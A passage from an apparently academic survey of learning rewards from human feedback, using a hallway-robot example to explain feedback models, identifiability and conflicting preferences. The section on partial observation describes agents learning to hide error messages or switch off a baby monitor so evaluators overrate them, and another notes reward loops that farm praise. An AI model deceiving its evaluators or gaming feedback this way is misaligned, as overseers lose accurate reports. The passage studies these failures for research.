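When a person gives feedback on actions as they happen, the agent also needs a model of when that person stays silent. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) includes one in its algorithm, SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning). In this model, the trainer first decides whether the action was right, and makes an error with probability ε. The trainer then stays silent with probability μ⁺ if they judged the action right, or μ⁻ if they judged it wrong. Otherwise, they praise or scold according to that judgment.

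| Feedback | Probability if the action was right | Probability if it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁺) | ε(1 − μ⁺) |
| Blame | ε(1 − μ⁻) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁻) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ | εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ |

Suppose the hallway robot sweeps and the owner says "well done". With ε = 0.05, praise is 19 times as likely if sweeping was right as if it was wrong, so the probability of sleep rises from 0.5 to 0.95. The demonstration raised it only to 0.81. Under SABL, the trainer errs at the same rate whether the mistake would be trivial or disastrous, whereas under the Boltzmann formula, large mistakes are rarer than small ones. Each figure is correct only if its assumptions describe this owner.

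If the owner says nothing, the robot's conclusion depends entirely on the owner's habits. Loftin and colleagues used the values of μ⁺ and μ⁻ below in a simulation.

| Owner's habit | μ⁺ | μ⁻ | Probability of sleep after silence | What the robot does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises and scolds | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | Sweeps |
| Mostly praises | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.14 | Vacuums |
| Mostly scolds | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.86 | Sweeps |

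If an owner scolds but rarely praises, a robot that expects praise could therefore start vacuuming outside the child's door, even though the owner is content with the sweeping.

These habits varied in Loftin and colleagues' user studies, where 93 participants usually responded to both right and wrong actions, 125 mostly responded only to right ones, 6 mostly responded only to wrong ones, and 3 rarely responded at all. Participants taught an animated dog to chase rats from twelve positions around a field. The dog learned the whole task in 53% of sessions with SABL, compared with 17% for an algorithm that ignored silence and 19% for one that counted it as a reward of zero. Another version of SABL infers the trainer's habits from positions where it already knows the right action. In a second study, whose participants had experience training dogs, this version learned the whole task in 50% of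 sessions, compared with 23% for plain SABL.

Loftin and colleagues also ran a simulation that comes close to the hidden-reward design. The agent moved around a grid with 48 possible goals and two kinds of obstacle that it might have to avoid, which made 192 candidate rewards. It received no reward and learned only from a simulated trainer's feedback. When the trainer mostly gave praise, an agent that knew this habit identified the right behaviour after about 65 steps, and one that had to infer the habit took about 69. An agent that assumed the trainer would both praise and scold needed about 153 steps, and one that expected mostly scolding failed in most runs.

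### Language

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) unifies these formulas by treating every kind of feedback as a choice that a person makes in light of the reward, often without meaning to communicate anything. Pushing a robot away is a choice not to let it continue. For language, the options are the things the person might have said. If the hallway owner can say "be quick" or "be quiet", and the robot takes the first to mean vacuuming and the second to mean sweeping, then it learns exactly as much about the reward from hearing "be quiet" as from watching the owner sweep.

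People also give reasons for their feedback. An owner who worries about the child is much more likely to say "Stop, you'll wake her" than one who just hates the noise. A probabilistic agent can use this difference only if its observation model assigns probabilities to whole sentences. Many systems use much less of what people say. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), a language model reads each reply and labels it positive, neutral or negative. The model is instructed to count moving on to the next stage as positive and to lean towards negative when a reply sounds neutral. Nobody has to label anything by hand, but the labels leave out the reasons, and the instructions fix the meaning of a lukewarm reply in advance for every user.

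In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026), how much shopping assistants gained from training on users' replies depended on the wording. Replies helped most when users explicitly criticised a recommendation or hinted at a preference the assistant had missed, and slightly less when they compared products. Bare rejections still helped, but they were the hardest to learn from because they show that something is wrong without showing what.

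### Why praise can't simply be the reward

If each "well done" is worth a point, the hallway robot can keep earning points by sweeping up some dirt, tipping it out and sweeping it up again. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) note that earlier researchers had often found such loops, known as positive reward cycles. A trainer can avoid them only by making sure that the feedback around any loop doesn't add up to a gain, and few people think about praise that way.

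MacGlashan and colleagues also showed that people can praise or blame the same action depending on how the learner behaved before. They asked participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones, rating each step from −50 to 50. Some participants learned that their dog was already "bad" at the task, others that it was "alright" or "good", and the dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the "alright" route, which avoids the green squares but isn't the shortest.

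| Earlier behaviour | Mean rating of the first step in round three | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People rated the step against what they had come to expect. MacGlashan and colleagues model this with the advantage function, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the agent's current policy, and V is the expected return from following that policy from the start.

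In the hallway, suppose sleep matters most and the robot could also wait until the nap is over, which is worth 9. If the robot has always vacuumed, sweeping has an advantage of 18 and the owner praises it warmly. Once it always sweeps, the advantage of sweeping is zero and the owner stops praising it. Once it has learned to wait, sweeping has an advantage of −1 and the owner complains mildly. A robot that stores these comments as rewards for sweeping will stop valuing sweeping just as it gets good at it. MacGlashan and colleagues report a case of this kind of unlearning on a physical robot.

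This is also a problem for SABL, which assumes that feedback depends only on the action and the behaviour the trainer wants. When a robot that used to vacuum hears "well done" for sweeping, SABL lowers the probability of any candidate under which waiting is best by a factor of 19 relative to one under which sweeping is best. But the owner only meant that sweeping was better than vacuuming. A more accurate observation model would include what the owner thinks the robot usually does.

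MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH, treats each comment as an estimate of the advantage and adjusts the policy directly. They used it to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a later version converges if trainers give feedback based on the advantage. But COACH doesn't track how likely each candidate reward is, so it can't calculate when a question is worth asking.

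### Rewards that no amount of feedback can separate

If two candidate reward functions give the same probability to every piece of feedback a person might provide, Bayes' rule never changes the ratio of the two functions' probabilities. An agent that starts by assigning one function three times the probability of the other will still do so after a million demonstrations.

Ramachandran and Amir give a small example in which an expert keeps moving around a loop of states. The reward might be at any of three of these states, since each would explain the expert's behavior. For this reason, they wanted a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single best guess.

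*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much about the reward each source leaves undetermined when the agent has unlimited data and a correct model of the person. Two ways of altering a reward function matter most. In potential shaping, each state s gets a number Φ(s), and the reward for moving from s to s′ changes by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). This keeps the ranking of policies the same, because it is like paying the robot a deposit when it enters a room and taking it back when it leaves. The second moves reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the action's average reward fixed.

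| Source of unlimited data | What the agent still can't determine |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational behaviour | Any alteration that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Boltzmann-rational behaviour | Potential shaping, and how an action's average reward divides between its outcomes |
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of whole histories | Potential shaping that gives every starting state the same Φ, and rewards for steps that can never be reached |
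| Bradley-Terry comparisons of any fragments | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of any fragments | Rewards for impossible steps, and at least the overall scale of the rewards |

A person who makes mistakes can be more informative than one who never does. If an owner prefers sweeping to vacuuming 97% of the time and β is 0.2, the robot can infer that sweeping is better by about 18 points. An owner who always prefers sweeping shows only that it is better. Skalse and colleagues warn that inferring the size of the gap depends on people's errors following the Boltzmann formula exactly. It also requires knowing β, since the same 97% would mean a gap of 36 points if β were 0.1.

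### When ambiguity does harm

An agent doesn't need to resolve an ambiguity if all the remaining candidates recommend the same act. In the hallway example, vacuuming when sleep matters was worth −10 on average, with 10 if the child stayed asleep and −30 if she woke. Another owner might find the noise itself unbearable and value vacuuming at −10 whether or not the child wakes. Both owners value sweeping at 8, so on average sweeping is better than vacuuming for either of them.

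| | Owner minds her waking | Owner minds the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum, child wakes half the time | −10 | −10 |
| Vacuum, child always wakes | −30 | −10 |
| Vacuum, child never wakes | 10 | −10 |
| Sweep | 8 | 8 |

In the original house the two owners behave identically, so the robot cannot learn from demonstrations which one it has. This is harmless because it should sweep either way, and it remains harmless if the family moves somewhere with thin walls, where vacuuming would always wake the child. But if the child starts to sleep through any noise, one owner would want the robot to vacuum and the other would be furious if it did.

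Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an agent learns from a source that fixes only the average reward of each action, the learned reward can imply any value for an action wherever the probabilities of its outcomes change. The theorem requires rewards to depend on how an action turns out, as they do here. It holds however small the change is, though small changes need extreme rewards. If the child's chance of waking fell only from 50% to 40%, vacuuming would beat sweeping only under a reward that gave more than 80 for a quick clean with her asleep and less than −100 for waking her. A designer who is confident that no reward lies outside −50 to 50 can rule out such a reward.

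Richer feedback would help too. The owner could compare a recording in which the vacuum cleaner wakes the child with one in which it doesn't. An owner who minds only the noise would choose between them at random, while one who minds the child waking would almost always choose the recording in which she stays asleep. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of feedback reduces the ambiguity whenever each rules out some rewards that the other doesn't. They add that most sources appear to leave similar ambiguity within one environment, so observing people in several environments may be more useful than collecting several kinds of feedback in one.

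### Bad values or bad planning?

An owner who vacuums outside the child's room may not care whether she sleeps, or may care a great deal and have forgotten she was there. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how far this problem goes. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including all the person's biases. The agent sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and has to infer both parts. Any reward at all fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. For example, all of these fit everything the owner ever does:

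- a planner that ignores rewards, with a reward of 0 for everything
- a perfectly rational planner, with a reward of 1 for whatever the owner does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that always picks the worst option, with a reward of −1 for whatever the owner does and 0 for anything else

Seeing the owner in more environments doesn't help, because the result holds even if the agent can already predict everything the owner will do.

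Preferring simple explanations isn't enough to identify the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. They prove that the three explanations above are among the simplest possible in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also adds almost nothing to the program's length, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish an owner who wants the child to sleep from one who wants her awake and always does the opposite of what would achieve it.

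They argue, but don't prove, that the explanation people would consider reasonable is much longer. It has to specify exactly how and when each bias operates. For example, it has to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

The result doesn't rule out Bayesian learning about ethical rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers have to add normative assumptions, which say what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which rewards are plausible. The Boltzmann formula with a chosen α and SABL's error rate are both assumptions of this kind. People must share such assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational, but a designer can't check them against behaviour alone. The designer could ask the owner "was that a mistake?", but the answer would also need interpreting, and Armstrong and Mindermann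 cite evidence that people's reports of their own values change with the order of the questions.

### Judging what one only partly sees

So far, the person has known what the agent did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study evaluators who see only part of it. In their model, a person who sees observations o forms a belief about what really happened, and then compares expected returns under that belief:

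P(o₁ preferred to o₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (E[G | o₁] − E[G | o₂])))

In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide its error messages. If the user isn't suspicious enough of a log without errors, an assistant trained in the ordinary way learns to hide the messages.

The hallway robot could do the same with a baby monitor. Suppose it vacuums with the monitor switched off, and the owner, who minds if the child wakes, thinks there is only a 4% chance that the child woke. The owner then values the outcome at 0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 30 = 8.4, slightly more than the 8 for sweeping. Since vacuuming wakes the child half the time, the true expected value is −10. A robot that takes the owner's preferences at face value will learn to switch off the monitor.

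Lang and colleagues describe two faults in trained agents. In deceptive inflation, an agent leads people to overestimate it by more than an optimal agent would, and looks better as a result. In overjustification, an agent gives up real reward to avoid being underestimated. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. Assuming that each state always produces the same observation, they prove that a policy produced by ordinary training from comparisons has at least one of these faults if it isn't truly optimal and the truly optimal policies don't look best to the evaluator. The problem would disappear if the evaluator knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly, since they could then judge it correctly without watching.

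A better observation model includes what the person could see. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated evaluator in four small cases. Ordinary training failed in all four, while training that accounted for the evaluator's partial view found the best policy in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that the feedback would not be enough to determine the answer.

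Even a correct model may not be enough, as the monitor example shows. The owner's choices reveal only the average value of "monitor off", weighted by the owner's belief about whether the child is woken. If the owner puts that chance at 4%, a reward of −30 for waking the child unheard and 10 for letting her sleep averages 8.4, but so does a reward of 210 for waking her unheard and 0 for letting her sleep. Both fit every comparison the owner will ever make, yet a robot maximizing the second would switch off the monitor and wake her as often as it could. Potential shaping is harmless by comparison because it never changes which policy is best.

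A designer can exclude the absurd candidate by stating in advance that waking the child is equally bad whether or not anyone hears it. The designer also needs to know what the evaluator believes. Lang and colleagues prove that when no ambiguity remains, small errors in the designer's model of those beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. They acknowledge that people don't form beliefs about every detail of a complex environment, and suggest modelling only what people expect about the features that matter to them.

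### Choosing what to ask for

If different kinds of feedback reveal different things about the reward, an agent should choose between them. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a robot that chooses how to get feedback as it learns to avoid side effects such as breaking vases. It can ask people to approve an action, correct it, rank two actions or demonstrate a safe one, or it can track where they look. When people approve or correct an action, they can also say how serious the damage would be, which makes seven formats in all.

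The robot groups similar situations and asks more questions about the groups where recent answers contradicted its predictions. It then picks a feedback format, favouring those that have taught it a lot, that the person is likely to answer and that take them little effort. It also gives a bonus to formats it has rarely received. In simulations of four tasks, it needed relatively few answers to learn to avoid side effects.

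The method assumes that every answer is accurate and interprets some crudely. If both actions in a ranking are safe, the person picks one at random and the robot marks the other as unacceptable. Under a Bradley-Terry model, each action would be equally likely to be picked in that case, so one answer would provide almost no evidence about either.

How much the robot learns from an answer is also different from the value of that information, which is the expected gain in reward from having it. Suppose the hallway robot thinks the owner is equally likely to mind the waking or the noise. If the child wakes half the time, even a complete answer is worth nothing, because the robot will sweep regardless. If she sleeps through anything, a reliable answer raises the expected reward from 8, for sweeping, to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9, so the robot should ask as long as the interruption reduces the reward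 by less than 1 point. The format of the question also matters. Both owners are equally likely to praise sweeping, so praise would teach the robot nothing. Asking the owner to compare the two recordings of vacuuming would teach it something, but half the time an owner who minds the noise will also choose the one in which the child stays asleep. That choice raises the probability that the owner minds the waking only from 0.5 to about 0.67, so the robot would still sweep. It would need four such answers in a row before vacuuming became the better choice. Asking directly whether the noise or the waking is the problem would be quicker, provided the answer is reliable.

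### Acting cautiously on what remains

When nobody is available to ask, the robot has to act on the candidate rewards it hasn't ruled out. If the child never wakes, vacuuming instead of sweeping gains 2 points if the owner doesn't mind the noise and loses 18 if the owner does. An agent that maximises expected reward therefore vacuums only if it is more than 90% sure that the owner doesn't mind. Lang and colleagues suggest research on agents that act conservatively when feedback is consistent with several rewards.

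Different ways of being conservative can lead to different choices, though, as the monitor example shows. Suppose the robot has kept the absurd candidate, under which vacuuming with the monitor off is worth 105 on average. Under the sensible candidate it is worth −10, and under both, sweeping is worth 8. A robot that guards against the lowest possible reward will sweep. A robot that guards against the largest regret, meaning the reward it loses compared with the best choice, will switch off the monitor and vacuum, because sweeping could lose it 97 points and vacuuming only 18. A robot that maximises expected reward will do the same if it gives the absurd candidate a probability above about 16%.

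A cautious agent has the weakest guarantee when its designer rules out no reward functions. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to an agent that knows only that rewards lie between −1 and 1. Whatever the agent does, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst regret possible. With two actions and one decision, the worst possible regret is 2, and tossing a coin guarantees an expected regret of no more than 1. No other rule can guarantee a lower expected regret without an assumption about which rewards are plausible or how people's behaviour reflects them.

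## What if people contradict themselves or one another?

An owner may tell the hallway robot on Monday that quiet matters most and on Thursday that speed does, or two owners may disagree about this on the same day. The harm from such contradictions depends on what causes them and whether the agent's observation model allows for that cause.

### When one answer is not enough

In Abel and colleagues' version of Cake or Death, the person who answers is always right. In a variant that is not in their paper, the answer is right with probability q. The starting odds are still even, and the scores are still 1 for a cake and 3 for three deaths.

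If an answer is correct with probability q, an agent that asks once and follows the answer has an expected reward of 0.5 × q × 1 + 0.5 × q × 3 = 2q. Killing without asking has an expected reward of 1.5, so asking once helps only if q is above 0.75. At q = 0.7, hearing "cake" makes the expected reward 0.7 for baking and 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 for killing. Asking is useless here because the agent would kill three people whatever it heard.

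Two questions can still be useful at q = 0.7 if their errors are independent.

| Answers | Probability | Belief in cake afterwards | Best action | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cake" twice | 0.29 | 0.84 | Bake | 0.84 |
| One of each | 0.42 | 0.50 | Kill | 1.50 |
| "Death" twice | 0.29 | 0.16 | Kill | 2.53 |

The average is 1.61, so asking both questions adds 0.11, although asking only one adds nothing. An agent that judged questions one at a time would never ask the first, but a POMDP solver plans ahead and finds the pair. If the first answer is "death", it skips the second question, because it would kill whatever the second answer was. It asks 1.5 questions on average, so the plan is worthwhile if the penalty per question is less than about 0.07 points.

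Answers often share errors, for instance when someone misunderstands the question the same way each time. If the second answer always repeats the first, it adds nothing and the value stays at 1.5. An agent that wrongly treats such answers as independent raises its belief to 0.84 after hearing "cake" twice and bakes, although the correct belief is 0.7 and killing has the higher expected score. It expects 1.61 from its plan but gets 1.4, which is less than if it had never asked. An agent that believes q is 0.9 when it is 0.7 also gets 1.4.

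The threshold of 0.75 comes from the problem's odd rewards. If each wrongful death carried a penalty of 1 point, a single answer would be worth having whenever q was above about 0.57. At q = 0.7, it would raise the expected score from 0.5 to 0.95.

### How often do people change their moral answers?

Measuring q for a moral question requires already knowing the right answer, but researchers can check whether people give the same answer twice. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked members of the public which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 of these choices, and participants could complete ten sessions over two weeks. Every session included the same six choices, but the researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered their details to make the repeats harder to recognise.

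The first study recruited 30 people and analysed the 19 who gave at least 300 answers. The second recruited 82 and analysed 52. Its patients differed in expected years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant and obesity.

When almost everyone agreed about a case, individuals repeated their own choice about 99% of the time. In controversial cases, people departed from their usual choice around 10–18% of the time, according to the paper's abstract, though the averages listed for cases that actually divided participants range from 10% to 14%. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study never changed an answer.

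Haste doesn't seem to explain this. In the second study's three controversial cases, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds on average compared with 9.1. The number of details on which the patients differed didn't explain much either. The difficulty of the choice was a better predictor. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave each detail, used the weights to score both patients, and found that people changed their answers more often when the scores were close. In the controversial cases, the correlation between the gap in scores and the stability of people's answers was 0.43.

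Part of that link may come from the method, because the researchers estimated the weights from all of a person's answers, including those to the repeated cases. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, avoided this problem by estimating the weights from the other cases only. It still found that people changed their answers more often when the scores were close. The analysis covered 404 people who had completed three to five sessions. On average, they changed their answers 6–20% of the time, and more often in cases with more tradeoffs.

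This pattern broadly fits the Boltzmann-rational model, and choosing the worse of two nearly equal options loses little by the person's own standard. But Boerstler and colleagues point out that close cases reveal the most about where a person draws the line, so an agent needs answers to the questions that people answer least reliably. They add that the choice still matters to the patients even if the person choosing is indifferent.

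If the changes are random slips from a correct view, q is about 0.86 in the controversial cases, and one question in Cake or Death raises the expected score from 1.5 to 1.72. But people can also give the same wrong answer two weeks later. Asking the same person again protects the agent against slips but not against a settled mistake, because the person's answers share that error.

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate statistical model on each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Predictions from two models of the same person matched for about 80% of pairs, only slightly more than the roughly 74% for models of two different people. For simulated people who followed fixed rules, predictions from same-person models matched for about 88% of pairs, so the modelling itself accounts for some of the disagreement. The samples were small and mostly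 from the United States, and participants had nothing at stake.

### Noise or a change of mind?

A person who answers the same case differently a second time may have made a mistake or reconsidered. Keswani and colleagues (2025) grouped participants by how consistently they answered repeated cases and by how much the models fitted to successive sessions agreed.

| Answers to repeated cases | Models from session to session | People | What changed |
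|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They relied increasingly on a few details |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | They relied increasingly on a few details |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Little, and they kept using many details |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | The weights they gave to details shifted a lot |

When the researchers trained a neural network on each person's own answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people in the bottom row than for those in the top row. Its predictions for people in the bottom row also tended to get worse with time after training.

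When people come to rely on fewer details, an agent should trust their earlier answers if they are tired, but their later ones if they have worked out what matters to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that records of choices, even over several sessions, can't show which is true, and recommend asking people for their reasons.

An agent that assumes the hidden reward never changes has to treat every contradiction as noise. Suppose the hallway owner says "speed" ten times, then changes their mind and says "sleep" from then on. If the robot assumes that answers are right 90% of the time, each new answer only cancels one old answer, so it keeps vacuuming through nine requests for quiet and starts sweeping after the tenth. A robot that allows a 5% chance of a change of mind before each answer would raise its probability for sleep to about 0.35 after the first request. It would start sweeping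 then, because sweeping is better whenever that probability is above 0.25.

The more flexible robot will also sweep after a single slip by an owner who still wants speed. Sweeping then loses 6 points, while vacuuming when sleep matters loses 18, so flexibility is worth having here. The robot still needs a reasonable estimate of how often people change their minds.

### When someone is torn

People may also contradict themselves because their values conflict. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about which patients should receive a kidney. Four changed an opinion during the conversation, and six expressed uncertainty. Ten used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum of the patients' details would not capture.

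In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) went back to the transcripts and found hesitation, self-correction or other signs of indecision in 18 of the 20 interviews. One person had to choose between a patient who had a dependent and would live ten more years, and a patient who had no dependents and would live twenty. They said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

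In Flanigan and Si's model, a person has several priorities, such as saving the most people and protecting family, and each priority gives its own ranking of the possible decision rules. In a trolley problem with the person's mother on one track and 1,000 strangers on the other, two strong priorities conflict. The person may have no settled preference to report, but a survey that forces a choice will still record an answer.

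Flanigan and Si simulated 40 people with different priorities and varied how they chose when they were torn or indifferent. They either tossed a coin, fell back on their most important priority, or picked the patient most like themselves. The learning algorithm always treated their choices as following the Bradley-Terry model. All three habits distorted its estimates of their priorities, with errors between 14% and 24% of the largest possible error. Coin tosses pushed the estimates in no particular direction, but falling back on the top priority exaggerated its weight in 38 of 40 runs, and choosing similar patients tilted the estimates towards the person's own traits in 35 of 40.

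Decisions based on these estimates were still good on average, because somewhat wrong weights often lead to the same choice of patient as the right ones. An agent can therefore tolerate forced answers in typical cases, but it should not present the learned weights as an accurate account of what the person values.

Letting people say that they are torn or indifferent can speed up learning considerably, because a report of indecision shows that a case is close to the line between two answers, while a forced choice shows only which side it falls on. An agent that learns to express indecision also has to learn when to do so. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that light additional training made language models agree with people more and report indecision more often, but that the models still misjudged when indecision was appropriate.

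People can't express some priorities by judging cases one at a time. For example, someone who doesn't want a policy to harm one group disproportionately can't judge a single case without knowing how the policy decides the others. Flanigan and Si show that the strongest priorities of this kind can't be detected from answers about individual cases, however many questions are asked.

### Do well-chosen questions still help?

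In active learning, an agent chooses its questions carefully, so it should need fewer of them. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested how well this works given the instability that Boerstler and colleagues had found. They simulated people who compared pairs of cases, usually by adding up weighted details, and asked each simulated person 5 to 50 questions. One active method picked the question whose answer should reveal the most about the person's preferences. Another picked the pair closest to its current estimate of where the person draws the line. A third method picked questions at random.

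| Problem with the answers | Active methods compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Errors, mostly in close cases | The information-seeking method stayed better even with a lot of noise, but the other lost its advantage |
| The person's weights vary from question to question | Little or no better, unless the variation was small |
| One early change of mind, five details per case | The information-seeking method recovered and moved ahead again within 10 to 20 questions |
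| One late change of mind, ten details per case | Similar or worse |
| The person uses if-then rules but the learner assumes weights | Similar or worse with few details, slightly better with many |
| The person uses many details that the learner can't see | Little advantage left |

Active learning did worst after drastic late changes because, unlike random questioning, it chooses each question based on earlier answers. Once those answers are out of date, it keeps asking questions that would have been informative about the old preferences.

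These simulations tested ways of choosing questions, not a complete POMDP agent. The methods selected questions to gain information, whether or not it would change a decision, and fitted one linear rule to all the answers, old and new. A POMDP agent could model changes of mind and ask only when an answer might affect what it does. But if its designer assumed fixed preferences, it would also use outdated answers to choose questions.

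*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes an active method that did well on most tasks when a computer program supplied consistent preferences. With crowd-sourced human labels, none of the methods tested predicted the labels well, and none did better with chosen questions than with random ones. Disagreement within the crowd may be part of the reason, since the main method assumes a single annotator.

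An agent can also look for the cause of a contradiction before it asks for more feedback. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a robot that identifies which features of a task its teacher's demonstrations left underspecified, then uses comparisons to fill those gaps. This suits a teacher who has demonstrated some aspects of the task well and neglected others, but it wouldn't by itself help with a teacher who has changed their mind.

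### One reward for people who disagree

In one of Boerstler and colleagues' cases, 53% of all answers favoured one patient and 47% the other. Most of this split came from people disagreeing with one another rather than contradicting themselves, since individuals repeated their own choice 86% of the time.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, examine what happens when a developer fits one reward function to contradictory answers. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects the answers but is missing from the learner's data, such as who answered, their instructions and their mood.

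With unlimited data and a model that can give each option any score, the usual Bradley-Terry fit provably ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an option beats the others. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain why in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. At the best fit, the share of comparisons that the model predicts an option will win equals the share it actually wins, and options with higher rewards have higher predicted shares.

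Suppose five people share the house with the hallway. Three care most about speed and two about the child's sleep. As before, vacuuming is worth 10 to the first group and −10 to the second, and sweeping is worth 4 and 8. Leaving the dirt until tomorrow is worth 0 to everyone. If each person always picks the option they value more, the options win these shares of their comparisons:

| What people compare | Vacuum | Sweep | Leave the dirt |
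|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuuming and sweeping only | 60% | 40% | – |
| All three options | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| All three, plus three near-copies of vacuuming | 54% | 52% | 32% |
| All three, but two people who want speed claim to prefer dirt to sweeping | 60% | 50% | 40% |

When people compare only vacuuming and sweeping, the learned reward favours vacuuming. It favours sweeping once people also compare both with leaving the dirt, although leaving it is nobody's first choice. Adding three clips of almost identical vacuuming reverses the ranking again. Halpern and colleagues consider this a realistic problem for language models, which can produce many paraphrases of the same answer. The bottom row shows that people can gain by misreporting their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn.

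Developers often replace the individual labels with the majority's choice before fitting the reward. According to Halpern and colleagues, this turns the procedure into the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many others they beat in a majority vote. In this household, vacuuming beats both alternatives three to two, so it ranks first even when all three options are included.

None of these procedures accounts for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from wealthy families and don't want to read about Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay for college. The learned reward discourages the chatbot from mentioning the grants. This saves most users a minor annoyance but deprives the others of information that might determine whether they can afford to go. The Borda count can also protect a minority, as it does when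 sweeping wins in the hallway. Halpern and colleagues say it is usually criticised for favouring bland options that few people strongly oppose.

### Learning the spread of opinion

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of scores for each option instead of one number. A wide range suggests that the option's value depends on something missing from the data. They tested this on comparisons between chatbot replies, in which some people had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The models weren't told which standard applied to each comparison.

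The researchers then showed the models pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful reply | Agrees with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| One score, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, both, judged by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
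| Range of scores, both, judged by the bottom 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from judging each reply by the low end of its range, which penalised replies that scored well on one standard and badly on the other. Learning a range did not help by itself. Judging by the low end works when the low scores represent a real danger, but in a population of users it could let a few people with extreme objections block something that would greatly help everyone else.

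The range of scores also differs from a belief in a POMDP. A belief about a fixed reward usually narrows as informative answers arrive, but the range stays wide however much data the model has, because the people or standards behind the answers differ. An agent can't tell from the range whether two people disagree or one person keeps changing their mind, and it needs to know this to decide whether to ask the same person again or someone else.

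### Who should teach the agent?

A belief-based agent can make the opposite mistake and treat disagreement as error. Suppose the hallway robot assumes that five people are describing the same hidden reward and each is right nine times in ten. Three answers of "speed" and two of "sleep" raise its probability for speed from 0.5 to 0.9, so it vacuums. With 30 answers of "speed" and 20 of "sleep", the proportions are the same, but the odds become about 3.5 billion to one. More answers eventually correct people's errors if those errors are random and independent, but they can make the agent more confident in its mistake if the observation model is wrong about why the answers conflict.

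The robot could detect a problem, because about 45 of the 50 answers should have agreed if its assumption were true. *Asking Smarter Questions* describes earlier methods that flag human input that none of a robot's hypotheses explains well. Once the robot detects a disagreement, its designer still has to decide whose views count.

Abel and colleagues suggest two possible ways to handle conflicting teachers. One is to make a single person responsible for teaching the agent and for what it then does. This makes it clear who is accountable, and the agent can treat contradictions as slips or changes of mind. But nobody else affected by the agent has a say. If the household's teacher is one of the three who want speed, the robot will vacuum outside the child's door. There is also no second teacher to reveal mistakes the first one makes consistently.

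Abel and colleagues' other suggestion is for the agent to learn each person's preferences and maximise some combination of them. With equal weights, the average reward in the five-person household is 2 for vacuuming and 5.6 for sweeping, so the robot sweeps. The main objection is that this requires comparing the strength of different people's preferences. Multiplying all of one speed-lover's rewards by 5 would put vacuuming first without changing that person's error-free choices. Rival ethical theories raise the same problem of scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

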